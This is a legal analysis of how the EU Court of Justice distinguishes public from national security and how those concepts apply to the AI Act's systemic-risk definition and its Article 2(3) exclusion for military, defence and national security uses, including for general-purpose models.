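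Suppose a gang encrypts the patient records of one hospital and demands a ransom. This is a serious crime, and it may also affect public security. Computer crime is on the Treaty list of cross-border offences that the Court relied on in *P.I.*, although one hospital is a small part of a country's health service. The attack is not a threat to national security, and under *G.D.* the risk that patients might die does not by itself make it one.

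The malware then spreads to forty hospitals. Emergency departments close, and some patients die while ambulances take them to other regions. The attack now disrupts an essential public service and endangers a large part of the population, so it is a matter of public security under *Tsakouridis*.

Whether it also threatens national security is arguable. The gang still wants only money, which makes this look like ordinary extortion on a larger scale. But the test in paragraph 135 depends on what an activity can do to a country's structures, and the Court did not mention motive. A government could reasonably argue that losing hospital care across half the country would seriously destabilise a fundamental social structure. The government would need evidence that this loss of care was happening or about to happen.

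Finally, investigators discover that a foreign intelligence service is directing the gang. The intruders also have access to the power grid and the emergency-call network, and plan to shut everything down on the day of a general election. The government now has concrete evidence of a planned attack on the functions of the State and on the population, which meets the definition of national security. The attack still threatens public security too, because the hospitals and their patients are in no less danger than before and the country's foreign relations are now also at risk.

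For the first attack, the police could have existing records frozen and use IP addresses to look for the gang. Once the government knew of the election plot, it could order telecoms companies to keep traffic and location data on everyone for a limited time. The malicious code might be identical in both cases, so neither its author nor a company whose product had helped to write it could have known from the code alone whether it would be used for ransom or to attack a State.

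### Drawing the line before a product is sold

Vogiatzoglou similarly argues that nobody can apply the distinction between national and public security "ex-ante when producing and placing an AI system in the market", because a threat can pass from one to the other as circumstances change. Knowing who the customer is does not always help, because national security authorities increasingly work with the police and with private companies. She concludes that a developer supplying systems for both purposes will have to build at least two types, one that complies with the AI Act and one that does not.

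Her argument is convincing where the law depends on the threat. A government that orders companies to keep data has a specific threat in mind and must stop when that threat passes, whereas a developer can only forecast what its customers and people who misuse its product might do. Forecasting is harder for a general-purpose model than for a specialised system, because the developer knows less about how people will use it.

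The argument is weaker where the law depends on the purpose of a sale, because a contract can restrict what the customer does with the product. The conclusion about two types of system also does not follow, because a developer could sell the compliant version to everyone. Vogiatzoglou herself suspects that building systems solely for national security to avoid the Act might not be profitable.

### Who decides what national security means

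Governments have long objected to the Court of Justice defining the limits of national security, because it is their sole responsibility. In the 2020 cases, nine of them argued that the ePrivacy Directive did not apply because the work of intelligence services was an essential function of the State and within their exclusive competence. The Court held that the Directive does apply where a national law imposes duties on private telecoms companies.

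Tzanou and Karyda (2022), in *Privacy International and Quadrature du Net*, accept that EU law should apply to such measures but find part of the reasoning unconvincing. In 2006 the Court had held that transferring air passengers' data to the United States to combat terrorism fell outside the EU's data protection directive because it related to public security. In 2020 the Court tried to reconcile that judgment with its new one by comparing the directive's wording with that of the ePrivacy Directive. Tzanou and Karyda call this analysis "circular" and think the Court should have openly abandoned the 2006 judgment. The Court had also treated measures against terrorism as a matter of public security in 2006, but by 2020 it used terrorism as its example of a threat to national security.

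Groussot and Petursson describe an "ongoing battle" between national courts and the Court of Justice for control of these concepts. The Court won control of the concept of public security long ago. In *Van Duyn* (1974), an early case on the free movement of workers, Advocate General Mayras argued that the Treaties contained no Community concept of public security. The Court nevertheless held that Member States could not determine the scope of the public policy exception alone, and it later applied the same rule to public security.

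National courts have resisted more strongly over national security. After the 2020 judgment, the Conseil d'État ruled that it had to review the EU standards against a French understanding of security and of what fighting terrorism required. It reserved the right not to apply any it found incompatible with French security needs. In *National Security Concerns as an Exception to EU Standards on Data Protection*, Turmo sees this as a new exception to the primacy of EU law, the principle that EU law prevails over conflicting national law.

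Other national courts avoid the conflict by not referring questions to the Court of Justice. Groussot and Petursson cite litigation over Huawei equipment as an example, and argue that the Court can hardly develop a solid test when so few cases reach it.

In September 2026 Advocate General Andrea Biondi gave the Court of Justice an opinion on two Lithuanian companies that had lost the chance to bid for public contracts because of alleged risks to national security. He proposed that each Member State assess its own national security needs, but within limits set by EU law. According to the Court's press release *Advocate General Biondi* (2026), the authorities would have to assess each company individually and rely on sufficiently recent evidence of a current threat. A court would have to be able to see all the evidence, including secret material. In her opinion on *Elisa Eesti*, Advocate General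 Tamara Ćapeta also said that national security measures must be proportionate, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union. Neither opinion binds the Court.

The Court has also referred to its definition outside data retention, in a judgment on public contracts and "essential security interests", according to *Safeguarding 'national security' in a public procurement context*, an article in the *Common Market Law Review*. The definition in paragraph 135 is therefore becoming the general EU definition of national security, although the legislature does not always set such limits. Stanford Law School's *The EU Space Act* (2026) criticises a national security clause in that proposed law because it does not specify the criteria by which Member States may identify a threat.

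Under the case law so far, the Court interprets the term, and each government judges whether the facts in its own country amount to a threat. Courts can review that judgment when the government's measures come within EU law. The Conseil d'État's ruling makes this division of work less secure in France than the Court's judgments suggest.

### Subset, higher tier or separate category?

The free-movement cases give some support to the view that national security is a subset of public security, so that every threat to national security is also a threat to public security, but not the reverse. Since *Richardt*, public security has covered both the internal and the external security of a State, which leaves little of national security outside it. Huhta quotes the observation that public security is the free-movement exception "most closely associated" with the traditional core of national sovereignty.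 But the Court has never held that national security is a subset of public security, and the two definitions come from different areas of law.

The data-retention judgments more directly support treating national security as a higher tier than public security. The Court held that national security is more important than public security and can justify measures that public security cannot. Seriousness is one of the features that distinguish the two, and the attack in the hospital example moves from public security to national security as it grows.

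There is also an argument that national security and public security are separate categories. Article 15(1) lists them as different aims, and the Court requires a measure to correspond "genuinely and strictly" to one of them. In *G.D.*, the Court also refused to create a category between them. But these rules classify the aims of government measures. They do not require each danger to belong to only one category, and the Court allows States to order targeted data retention for either aim.

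The judgments therefore best support the view that national security ranks above public security when a court examines a State's reasons for restricting rights, but that the same danger can threaten both. None of them holds that a threat stops affecting public security once it is grave enough to affect national security. Such a rule would be hard to reconcile with *Werner* and *Leifer*, where the Court accepted that exports linked to missile and chemical weapons programmes could threaten public security.

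## Does the case-law meaning carry over to the AI Act's definition of systemic risk?

In the free-movement cases, a Member State invokes public security to excuse a restriction that EU law would otherwise forbid, whereas in Article 3(65) of the AI Act, a negative effect on public security helps to trigger duties for a company. The Court of Justice has not yet interpreted Article 3(65), so it is open to argument how much of the case-law meaning applies there, given this difference.

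Some parts of the case-law meaning may carry over to the AI Act while others do not. The Court has identified the interests that public security protects, such as the functioning of institutions and the survival of the population. It has also set a threshold for how real and serious a threat to them must be, and it requires the State to prove its reasons and act proportionately. The legislature could have adopted the protected interests without the threshold or the rules of proof.

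### One meaning in every country, but not in every law

The Court normally gives a term in EU legislation the same meaning throughout the Union, unless the legislation refers to national law. It held this in *Ekro* (1984) because EU law has to apply uniformly. Article 3(65) does not refer to national law, so a company cannot choose the national definition of public security that suits it best.

That rule concerns differences between countries, not between EU laws. In *Martínez Sala* (1998), the Court held that the meaning of "worker" in EU law varies from one area of law to another. The meaning of "public security" could vary in the same way.

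Still, the AI Act's main legal basis is Article 114 TFEU, on the internal market, and the Court developed the concept of public security largely in disputes about that market. When legislators reuse an established term in the same field without redefining it, they presumably mean roughly what the Court meant. The Court has also carried the Treaty meaning of "public security" over to legislation before, when it interpreted a trade regulation in the 1995 export cases, although its reasons were peculiar to trade law.

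### The Court's formula in a law on data

*Regulation (EU) 2018/1807* is the best evidence that EU legislators have adopted the Court's formula. It bars Member States from requiring companies to keep non-personal data in a particular country, except on grounds of public security. Recital 18 ties this exception to EU law's own concept of public security, particularly Article 52 TFEU.

Recital 19 restates the case law, with its threshold of a "genuine and sufficiently serious threat" and the *Tsakouridis* list of examples, which includes military interests. It adds "issues of public safety", particularly the investigation and prosecution of crime.

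Like most of the AI Act, this Regulation is based on Article 114, and its recital 12 repeats that national security is the sole responsibility of each Member State. The legislators evidently saw no contradiction between leaving national security to the Member States and using a concept of public security broad enough to include military interests.

But public security still has its traditional role in the Regulation on non-personal data, as a justification that a State can invoke. Irion (2018), in *Public Security Exception in the Area of non-personal Data*, a briefing for the European Parliament, criticised the Commission's draft because its main rule did not specify whom it bound. She feared that the rule might interfere with private contracts about where to keep data. Recital 4 of the final version clarifies that companies remain free to agree on a location.

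Irion thought the formula correctly summarised the case law, but noted that the Court had applied the concept "in a highly contextualized manner" and never to data processing. Her main test case was Estonia's "data embassy", state-controlled servers in Luxembourg that could keep essential government services running if a cyber-attack or natural disaster stopped the data centres at home. She thought a court would very likely accept this as a matter of public security, by analogy with the fuel supplies in *Campus Oil*, but was less sure that every part of the scheme would be proportionate. The interests protected under the case law therefore extend easily to digital technology, though whether a measure is proportionate still depends on the facts.

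The AI Act has no equivalent of recital 19. This omission is only weak evidence that the legislators knew how to refer to the Treaty meaning and chose not to do so in 2024, because they did not explain "public health" or "society as a whole" in the definition either.

### Public security as a duty on companies

The Digital Services Act of 2022 made public security a company's responsibility before the AI Act did. Article 34 requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year. These risks include "actual or foreseeable negative effects" on civic discourse, elections and public security. Article 3(65) of the AI Act uses almost the same words, adding only "reasonably" before "foreseeable".

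The Digital Services Act uses the term again in Article 36, which defines a crisis as an extraordinary situation that poses "a serious threat to public security or public health" to the whole Union or a significant part of it. The Commission can then require platforms to assess whether they are contributing to the threat and to take measures against it, initially for up to three months. Recital 91 lists armed conflict, terrorism, earthquakes and hurricanes as possible causes.

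These two Articles suggest that "public security" identifies the protected interest, and that the surrounding words determine how serious the danger must be. A platform must assess any foreseeable negative effect on public security, but the Commission can use its crisis powers only against a serious threat. If the term already implied the high threshold set in the free-movement cases, the legislators would have had less reason to specify a serious threat in one Article and any negative effect in the other.

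The examples in recital 91 also match the breadth of the case law. They include earthquakes, which have no human perpetrator, like the fuel shortage that Ireland feared in *Campus Oil*. They also include armed conflict and terrorism, which are matters of national security too, yet the legislators treated them as threats to public security that can justify EU measures against companies. In a 2023 recommendation on the Digital Services Act, the European Commission likewise linked serious threats to public security with incidents that risk "destabilising political and social structures". This is close to the Court's definition of national security in *La Quadrature du Net*.

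Recital 118 of the AI Act addresses large platforms that build a general-purpose model into their service. Their risk management under the Digital Services Act should normally count as meeting the corresponding duties under the AI Act, unless the model creates significant systemic risks that the Digital Services Act does not cover. This arrangement would make little sense if "public security" meant something quite different in each law.

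However, *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) points out that, unlike the AI Act, the Digital Services Act does not require an impact on the Union market or limit systemic risk to the most advanced services. The paper also attributes the lack of detailed guidance on elections and public security in the Digital Services Act's recitals to disagreement between Member States over platforms' responsibility for political speech. The Digital Services Act therefore supports applying the term "public security" to companies, but does little to define it.

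### Conditions that do not fit a company

The Court reads derogations strictly because each one is an exception to a freedom. Article 3(65) is not an exception, so this reason does not apply to it. A strict reading would also reduce the protection that the Act is meant to provide. The practical difference may be small, because strict reading has mostly limited what States may do in the name of public security. It has not stopped the Court from extending the term to fuel supplies, industrial ovens and drug gangs.

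The companies have a different claim to protection, because the Commission can fine them and they need to be able to tell what the law requires. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act "institutionalises" uncertainty about general-purpose models rather than resolving it, making systemic risk a flexible legal category. That flexibility is a reason to keep the established list of interests, because a company can at least look up the judgments, whereas it would have to guess at an entirely new meaning.

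The requirement of a present threat is harder to transfer, because it comes from a test for individuals, whom a court can judge by their own conduct. The basic test goes back to *Bouchereau* (1977), in which a London court was considering whether to recommend deporting a Frenchman convicted of possessing drugs. The Court of Justice held that relying on public policy requires a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society, beyond the disturbance that any breach of the law involves.

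A company has to assess its model before anyone has misused it. If only present threats counted, the words "reasonably foreseeable" in Article 3(65) would have almost no effect. The requirement that a threat be present was also never universal. The Court left out the word "present" in its case on foreign investment, and the legislators left it out of recital 19.

The AI Act uses a stricter formula in Article 5, which generally bans the police from using live facial recognition in public places. One of the few exceptions covers a "genuine and present or genuine and foreseeable threat of a terrorist attack". The legislators borrowed this language from the surveillance cases when limiting intrusion by the State, but did not use it in the definition of systemic risk.

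Governments are also better placed than companies to assess threats to some of the protected interests. A foreign ministry can judge whether an export would seriously disturb its country's relations with another, but a company can hardly make that judgment for 27 governments. Foreign relations may remain part of the concept of public security, but a provider could therefore reasonably be expected to foresee only obvious dangers to them, such as a model that would help someone fake an order to launch an attack.

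### The term elsewhere in the AI Act

The Act uses "public security" in several other places, not always in the same sense. Its definitions of law enforcement take their wording from Directive 2016/680, which governs data processing by the police. Recital 12 of that Directive gives the policing of demonstrations, major sporting events and riots as examples, so the phrase in those definitions includes the everyday work of keeping order.

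Article 46 uses "public security" in a traditional derogation. High-risk AI systems, including some used by the police, must normally pass a conformity assessment before use. A national authority can authorise a system's use on its territory before that assessment is complete, for "exceptional reasons of public security" or to protect life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructural assets. In an emergency, police and civil protection authorities may start using a system and request authorisation afterwards. The Court would probably read this exception strictly, like any other derogation.

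Article 46 of the Act lists infrastructure separately from public security, although *Campus Oil* treated essential services as part of public security. The interests in the Act's lists can therefore overlap. This weakens any argument that harm to people falls outside "public security" in Article 3(65) merely because the definition also lists safety.

Article 78 requires authorities to keep information confidential to protect, among other things, "public and national security interests", so the legislators evidently did not regard the two terms as synonyms. Recital 24, to which Vogiatzoglou also refers, supports this reading. It contrasts military, defence and national security purposes with "law enforcement or public security purposes", which fall within the Act. But both provisions classify information or the purposes for which someone uses a system, whereas a danger has no purpose and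 can affect public and national security at once.

Recital 110, the most relevant recital, describes the systemic risks of general-purpose models. As reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 110*, it groups major accidents with "serious consequences to public health and safety" and separately lists effects on "democratic processes, public and economic security". This suggests that public security mainly concerns the State and its institutions. The Digital Services Act's grouping of public security with elections suggests the same. The recital's reference to economic security goes further than the case law, under which a State cannot invoke public security for purely economic aims. However, Article 3(65) leaves out economic security, and a recital cannot add to the Article it explains.

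### National export controls

Export law is a closer comparison than most of the AI Act's own provisions, because it also deals with dangerous capabilities. Article 9 of Regulation 2021/821, the current law on dual-use goods, lets a Member State ban exports of goods that are not on the common EU list, or require a licence for them. It may do so for reasons of public security, "including the prevention of acts of terrorism", or out of concern for human rights.

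According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2026), 19 of the 27 Member States have adopted controls under this Article. Germany's list includes fermenters that can grow dangerous microbes, if the buyer or destination is in Iran or North Korea. It also covers quantum computers and technology for making advanced chips, for any destination outside the EU and a group of listed countries. A quantum computer needs a licence if it has enough qubits, the basic units of quantum computing, and a low enough error rate.

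Like the AI Act's rules on models, the German rules on quantum computers apply to a general-purpose technology once it reaches a certain capability, without requiring evidence that a particular buyer plans to misuse it. Human rights concerns may explain some items on the German list, such as equipment for intercepting communications, but they are a less obvious reason to control quantum computers. Germany therefore appears to treat a foreseeable future danger as a matter of public security. The Court may not agree, but Germany's approach makes it seem less strange to extend public security from present threats to foreseeable ones.

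### *Öffentliche Sicherheit* and other translations

All the official language versions of the AI Act are equally authentic. German uses the same word for safety and security, so the German version of Article 3(65) lists *Sicherheit* and *öffentliche Sicherheit* side by side. Only the adjective *öffentliche* ("public") marks the distinction that English makes with two nouns.

*Öffentliche Sicherheit* is also a basic term of German police law, where its meaning is much wider than in EU law. In its 1985 *Brokdorf* decision, the Federal Constitutional Court explained that the term covers a person's life, health, freedom, honour and property, as well as the legal order and the institutions of the State. Even illegal parking can disturb *öffentliche Sicherheit*, because it violates the legal order. A German lawyer who read the AI Act this way would count nearly any crime that a model might assist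 as a threat to public security.

The Court held in *Bouchereau* that when language versions diverge, a court must look at the purpose and general scheme of the law, so no country's domestic meaning prevails. It also held that a breach of the law is not enough on its own to invoke public policy, let alone public security, which is a narrower concept. German courts are used to distinguishing the EU term from its domestic meaning. The first court to hear the *Tsakouridis* case read the EU term far more narrowly than a German police officer would read the same words.

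### Whose security counts

In the free-movement cases, a State that invokes public security is normally protecting its own security. Recital 19 likewise refers to the security "of a Member State". Article 3(65) does not specify whose security it protects, but it refers to the Union market, and Article 55 requires providers to assess risks "at Union level". One could conclude that only a danger to the Union as a whole counts.

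The wording of the systemic risk definition does not require harm to several Member States or to a significant part of the Union. Article 3(61) of the AI Act defines a "widespread infringement" partly by the number of Member States in which it causes harm, but the definition of systemic risk sets no such number. It also lacks the words "in significant parts" of the Union, which limit the crisis powers in the Digital Services Act. This difference could matter to a small country. An attack that paralysed Malta might not affect a significant part of the Union, but it would plainly threaten the public security of a Member State.

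A threat to one Member State can become a concern for others. Since 2021, Member States have been able to restrict exports of an item that another Member State has added to its national export list for reasons of public security (Sidley, *Global Arbitration, Trade and Advocacy Update*, 2021). Member States' security is even more closely linked when anyone in the EU can use a model, because a capability that endangers Estonia's institutions can also be used to attack Portugal's. The better view is that the security of any Member State counts, and the rest of the definition determines whether the danger is large enough to be systemic.

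### Three possible readings

These arguments leave three main ways to read "public security" in Article 3(65):

- **Narrow:** the term brings with it both the interests and the threshold of the free-movement cases, so there must be a genuine, present and sufficiently serious threat to a Member State.
- **Middle:** the term brings with it only the interests that the Court has recognised, and the AI Act's own conditions determine how likely and how large the harm must be.
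- **Broad:** the term covers public order and the prevention of crime generally, much as in German police law.

Suppose a company finds in testing that its new model can hold many thousands of convincing telephone conversations at once. A criminal group could use it to block the phone lines of a country's courts, tax offices and benefits agency for weeks. No one is known to be planning such an attack, and it would not physically hurt anyone.

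On the narrow reading, the company could disregard the danger to public security until there was evidence of a plot. On the middle reading, it would have to take the danger into account now, because the attack is foreseeable and would disrupt institutions and essential public services. On the broad reading, it would also have to take into account the model's use for ordinary telephone fraud, even if every public office kept working.

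The middle reading fits the Act best. The narrow reading conflicts with the word "foreseeable" and with the purpose of assessing risks before they materialise. The broad reading would make "public security" cover most of what the definition already protects as safety and fundamental rights, and courts prefer not to treat words in a law as superfluous. It also lacks support in the Court's judgments, apart from the disputed extension of public security to individual crimes in *P.I.*

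The choice between the middle and the broad reading would rarely change the outcome, because Article 3(65) has other conditions, including that the risk be specific to the most capable models. Hacker and colleagues take this to mean that such models must make the danger significantly greater than less advanced ones do. If older models could carry out the same telephone fraud almost as well, it would not be a systemic risk on any reading of "public security".

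The other interests in the list would often cover risks that a narrow reading of "public security" leaves out. If the callers blocked ambulance services instead of tax offices, people could die, which would count as an effect on safety. Even the attack on public offices could count as an effect on "society as a whole", since millions of people might lose their benefits or wait months for a court hearing. The provider's duties under Article 55 are the same whichever interest is at stake.

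No other interest in the list clearly covers harm to the State that the public hardly notices. For example, a model might be able to work out the locations of secret military depots from ordinary photographs. This would not directly injure anyone or disturb daily life, but *Albore* and recital 19 treat a risk to military interests as a matter of public security. On the middle reading, the provider would have to consider this risk if it also had a significant impact on the Union market.

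That last condition could be the main obstacle. Hacker and colleagues think that a separate market impact is necessary, but they see the market as a legal order that includes the protection of fundamental rights, not as purely commercial. If the Court extended that reasoning to public security, exposing the depots could meet the condition without any measurable loss of trade. If the Court required an economic effect, the provider could leave this risk out of its assessment even though the exposure clearly affected public security.

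## What does Article 2(3) exclude, and does it cover AI models?

A risk can meet every condition in Article 3(65) and still create no duties for a company if the AI Act does not apply to its product. A supplier to an army or intelligence service could argue that its product falls outside the Act under the second subparagraph of Article 2(3), which excludes AI systems with exclusively military, defence or national security purposes.

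The Court of Justice has not yet interpreted this exclusion. The most detailed official reading is in the *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025), which mainly concern the practices that Article 5 bans, such as social scoring. The guidelines are not binding, but they explain the same exclusion that a model provider would invoke.

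### Selling, supplying and using

The exclusion applies to placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service and using it. A company places a system on the market when it first supplies the system in the EU as part of its business, whether or not the customer pays. According to the guidelines, this includes supply by download, through cloud access or as software inside a physical product. Someone puts a system into service by supplying it to a customer for first use, or by starting to use it themselves, for the purpose the provider intended. The Act does not define "use", but the Commission takes it to cover any point in the system's life after it is placed on the market or put into service.

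"Where and in so far" means that the exclusion must be assessed separately for each of these acts. For example, when an army uses a commercial translation tool for military work, the Act does not apply to that use but still applies to the company's sale of the tool. *Recital 24* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) confirms this for any system sold for civilian or police purposes and later used for defence, with or without modification.

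Under a later sentence of recital 24, the Act applies to a system that has both an excluded purpose and one that is not excluded, and the provider must comply. The Commission's example is a company that offers the same remote biometric identification system, which can recognise people at a distance by their faces, for both police work and national security. This rule limits the recital's first sentence, which leaves out the word "exclusively" and, read alone, would exempt any system sold for military purposes, even if the company also sold it for others.

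A company with both defence and civilian customers would probably have to supply a separate system for defence to benefit from the exclusion. The words "in so far" give some support to splitting the sales of a single product and following the Act only for the civilian ones. But placing on the market means the *first* supply, and a company that offers one product to everyone makes a single offer with several purposes. The biometric example also counts against splitting, because the Commission requires the system to comply without distinguishing between customers. If the company did supply a separate defence system, anyone who later used it for civilian or police work would still have to make sure that it complied.

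### Which purposes count

The European Commission uses the definition of national security from *La Quadrature du Net*, so it does not accept whatever a government calls national security. It gives road safety and the organisation or administration of justice as examples from the case law of matters that fall outside the term.

The Act does not define "military" or "defence". The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law's *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)*, a campaign paper on the early drafts, pointed out that the Treaty provisions on the EU's common foreign and security policy do not define "military purposes" either. It asked whether an army's use of facial recognition on a peacekeeping or humanitarian mission would have a military purpose.

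Recital 24 of the final Act answers only part of that question. It justifies the exclusion partly by the EU's common defence policy, and the Treaty chapter on that policy covers peacekeeping, humanitarian and rescue tasks. But the recital also lists humanitarian purposes among those that bring a military system back under the Act. A system used on a peacekeeping patrol is therefore probably outside the Act, but the same system may be covered when soldiers use it to hand out food after an earthquake.

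The phrase "regardless of the type of entity" means that the exclusion depends on the purpose, not on who is acting. If an intelligence agency hires a private company to gather intelligence with live facial recognition, the company's use is outside the Act, just as the agency's own use would be. But a defence ministry that used AI to sort applications for civilian office jobs could not rely on its status as a defence ministry, and would have to argue that filling those jobs is a defence purpose.

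The Act applies to police forces when they use AI to fight crime, which includes preventing threats to public security. It is less clear whether the Act covers counter-terrorism, because the Court treats terrorism as a threat to national security. But Article 5 lets the police use live facial recognition against certain terrorist threats, under strict conditions. That exception would have little purpose if all police work against terrorism were already outside the Act.

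The Commission also considers that the Act covers the activities of Europol and Frontex, the EU's police and border agencies. This makes sense because Article 4(2) TEU leaves national security to the Member States, and an EU agency has no national security responsibility of its own to invoke.

### How the exclusion grew

The Commission's 2021 proposal excluded only AI systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". Slovenia, which chaired the Council in the second half of that year, added national security to the exclusion in a compromise text.

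In February 2021, four months after *La Quadrature du Net*, the Council adopted its negotiating position on a regulation to replace the ePrivacy Directive. The Council's text contained a broader exclusion, covering activities concerning national security and defence "regardless of who is carrying out those activities", including a private operator acting at a public authority's request. Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou (2024), in *National Security and New Forms of Surveillance*, describe this as an attempt to circumvent the Court's judgments and note that France in particular was dissatisfied with those judgments. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed regulation.

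The idea survived in the AI Act. The Council's November 2022 position included a similar clause covering any type of entity. Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou think the Court's judgments most likely prompted the clause, and that it reached the final text because several governments, led by France, persisted. Statewatch's *Automating Authority*, a report on AI in policing and border control, also describes the French authorities as playing a key role in weakening the Act's safeguards, though the report is mainly about exceptions for the police.

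A French-language commentary, *First Analysis of the EU Artifical Intelligence Act* (2024), agrees that the final text followed the Council on this point, but considers the exclusion justified because rules on autonomous weapons should be international rather than regional.

Civil society groups had argued for a much narrower exemption. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, supported by seven other organisations, wanted any exemption for national security to leave other EU law intact. It argued that nobody can tell in advance whether a technology will serve only national security. It gave the example of Pegasus, phone spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group. Pegasus was nominally for national security, but authorities allegedly also used it for law enforcement and abused it. The negotiators kept the exemption, but the word "exclusively" meets part of the objection, because a system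 sold for both national security and law enforcement has to comply with the Act.

The 2021 drafts of Article 2(3) excluded systems "developed" for military purposes, but the final text does not contain that word. The designers' intentions are therefore not decisive, as long as the system is sold, supplied or used only for an excluded purpose.

The 2021 drafts included the word "exclusively", the Council's 2022 position dropped it, and the final Article restored it. Recital 24 still opens with "If, and insofar as", which closely matches the draft wording in Algolia's *Article 2*. The recital therefore more likely lacks "exclusively" because it kept the Council's wording than because the exclusion is wider than it looks.

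### Systems, but not models

The wording of Article 2 makes it unclear whether the exclusion in paragraph 3 covers AI models. That exclusion names only AI systems, whereas paragraph 1(a) applies the Act to companies that place general-purpose AI models on the market, and the research exemptions in paragraphs 6 and 8 name "AI systems or AI models".

The simplest explanation is that the legislators meant what they wrote. The definition of a general-purpose model, quoted in *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024), follows the same pattern. It excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, but has no equivalent exclusion for defence.

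There is also a good reason to treat AI systems and models differently. A test based on purpose suits a system because it usually has an intended purpose. But a general-purpose model can do many things, and the risks the Act addresses come from those capabilities. Under Recital 97, models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations.

The Court also tends to read such exclusions narrowly. In *Latvijas Republikas Saeima* (2021), a case about public access to drivers' penalty points, it strictly interpreted the clause that excludes activities such as national security from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. If it takes the same approach to Article 2(3), it is unlikely to add "or AI models" to the text.

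The negotiators may have left models out of the exclusion by oversight. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, so the exclusion could only refer to systems, and it may not have been updated when the chapter on models was added. The result is odd, because the Act would not cover a missile's targeting software but would cover the general-purpose model it ran on, even if that model was built for the missile. The reasons for the exclusion in recital 24, which include the operational needs of national security work, apply just as well to models.

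The Slovenian text of 2021, which the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law quotes, is the best evidence on this point. Its two research exclusions also referred only to AI systems, so someone must have later added "or AI models" to both of them but not to the military exclusion a few lines above. This makes an oversight less likely, but it does not prove that the negotiators deliberately chose to regulate military models. They may have preferred not to reopen a clause that governments had fought hard over.

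The Digital Omnibus left Article 2(3) unchanged, but that is weaker evidence. The law's recitals, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), describe "targeted amendments" to solve implementation problems, and the legislators may not have considered military models.

A third argument is that the gap hardly matters because the competence clause in the first subparagraph of Article 2(3) is not limited to AI systems. The clause therefore also applies when a duty concerning a model would interfere with a Member State's powers over national security.

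This works better for some duties than for others. Suppose the AI Office asked a company for test results that revealed what an intelligence service could do with a secret model. The service could hardly do its work if its suppliers had to hand over such information, so the clause would probably protect that information. Article 55 also requires the provider to protect its model against theft, but that duty does not stop the State from doing anything, and a government would normally want the model protected too.

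The clause is also written for States, so it does not release a company from a duty just because a ministry is its customer. It refers only to national security, whereas the second subparagraph adds military and defence purposes. Most military work would qualify as national security anyway, but an army's catering or payroll might not.

The best reading is therefore that the purpose-based exclusion does not cover models, and that the competence clause protects a State where a particular duty would interfere with its national security work. The gap this leaves is smaller than it first appears, because people rarely use a model on its own. The European Commission counts an interface as a component of a system in its guidance on AI agents, so a model with an interface will usually be part of a system. Soldiers and intelligence officers nearly always use AI systems, and the exclusion covers that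 use. The dispute is about the duties of the company that made the underlying model.

### Supplying a defence ministry

A French military contract with Mistral, a French AI company that also sells its models to the public, raises these questions. On 8 January 2026, France's armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement to use Mistral's models, software and services, according to The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026). The ministry's defence AI agency oversees the agreement. The three-year contract includes AI assistants and tools for working with documents, according to Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making*. Marchandon reported that Mistral said its products would run on France's own infrastructure and that it would fine-tune models, meaning train them further for particular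 tasks.

The agreement also covers public bodies linked to the ministry, including the Atomic Energy Commission and the navy's hydrographic service. Both also do civilian work. The commission researches nuclear power, and the hydrographic service makes charts that merchant ships use. The exclusion would not cover a system they used for that work, even though they got it through a defence contract.

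In the simplest arrangement, a ministry uses the same model as everyone else. If officers summarise military reports with a public chatbot, the Act does not cover that use. The model is still on the market for the public, so its provider keeps all its duties, including any duty to report serious incidents. But the provider may never hear of an incident during a secret operation, because the Act does not require the ministry to report it to the provider.

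The exclusion is harder to apply when a provider adapts its public model for defence. Suppose the provider trains the model further on military documents and removes some refusals so that officers can plan for a chemical attack. The provider could argue that this version is a separate product with an exclusively military purpose. But the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models treat further training by the same provider as part of the same model's life. On that view, the provider's duties continue and its risk assessment should cover the defence version.

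There is also a practical reason for this, since anyone who stole the defence version would have a model that answers dangerous questions more readily than the public one. The ministry could still invoke the competence clause to keep its data and plans secret. It would be sensible for the provider to test and secure the model it developed and for the ministry to handle anything classified, but the Act does not specify this division.

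If the ministry or a contractor does the further training instead, it may become a provider itself, but under the same guidelines only if the change is large. The rough threshold is further training that uses a third of the computing power used to train the original model, far more than ordinary fine-tuning needs. The original provider would remain responsible for the model it placed on the market, but not for changes others made.

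The hardest case is a model that a company builds and supplies only for defence. Many military products do not raise this problem because they contain no general-purpose model. Airbus (2025), for example, announced a contract worth up to €50 million to add AI components to the weapons, communication and cybersecurity systems of the French armed forces. Systems like these, supplied only to the armed forces, are clearly excluded. A component trained only to recognise ships on a radar screen is not a general-purpose model, so the Act's rules on models do not apply to it.

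A large language model trained for military planning would probably be a general-purpose model, because the definition depends on what the model can do, not on how the provider sells it. Selling it to one ministry also seems enough to place it on the market, since the Act requires supply in the course of a commercial activity and a paid contract meets that requirement. Read literally, Article 2(3) would then exclude the planning system but leave the provider with its duties for the model.

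Under recital 97, a provider that sells a system containing its own model is treated as also placing the model on the market. The company could reasonably argue that selling the system cannot have this effect if the Act does not apply to the system at all. This argument is weaker when the ministry buys the model separately, and the word "always" in the same recital also counts against it.

It may be safer for a provider to dispute that its model has systemic risk. Even if the model crosses the computing threshold, the provider can argue that it is an exception. A model that one customer runs on a closed network has little direct effect on the Union market and no chain of other products through which a danger could spread. The AI Office could accept this argument without deciding whether Article 2(3) covers models. The argument would be harder to accept if the model were easy to steal, or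 if the provider planned to sell it to civilian customers later.

A ministry that built such a model itself would be in a stronger position, because the Act applies to models placed on the market and defines putting into service only for systems. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) examines the same problem for companies that keep their best models for their own use, and concludes that it remains open whether the Act applies. Unlike those companies, a ministry can also invoke the competence clause directly.

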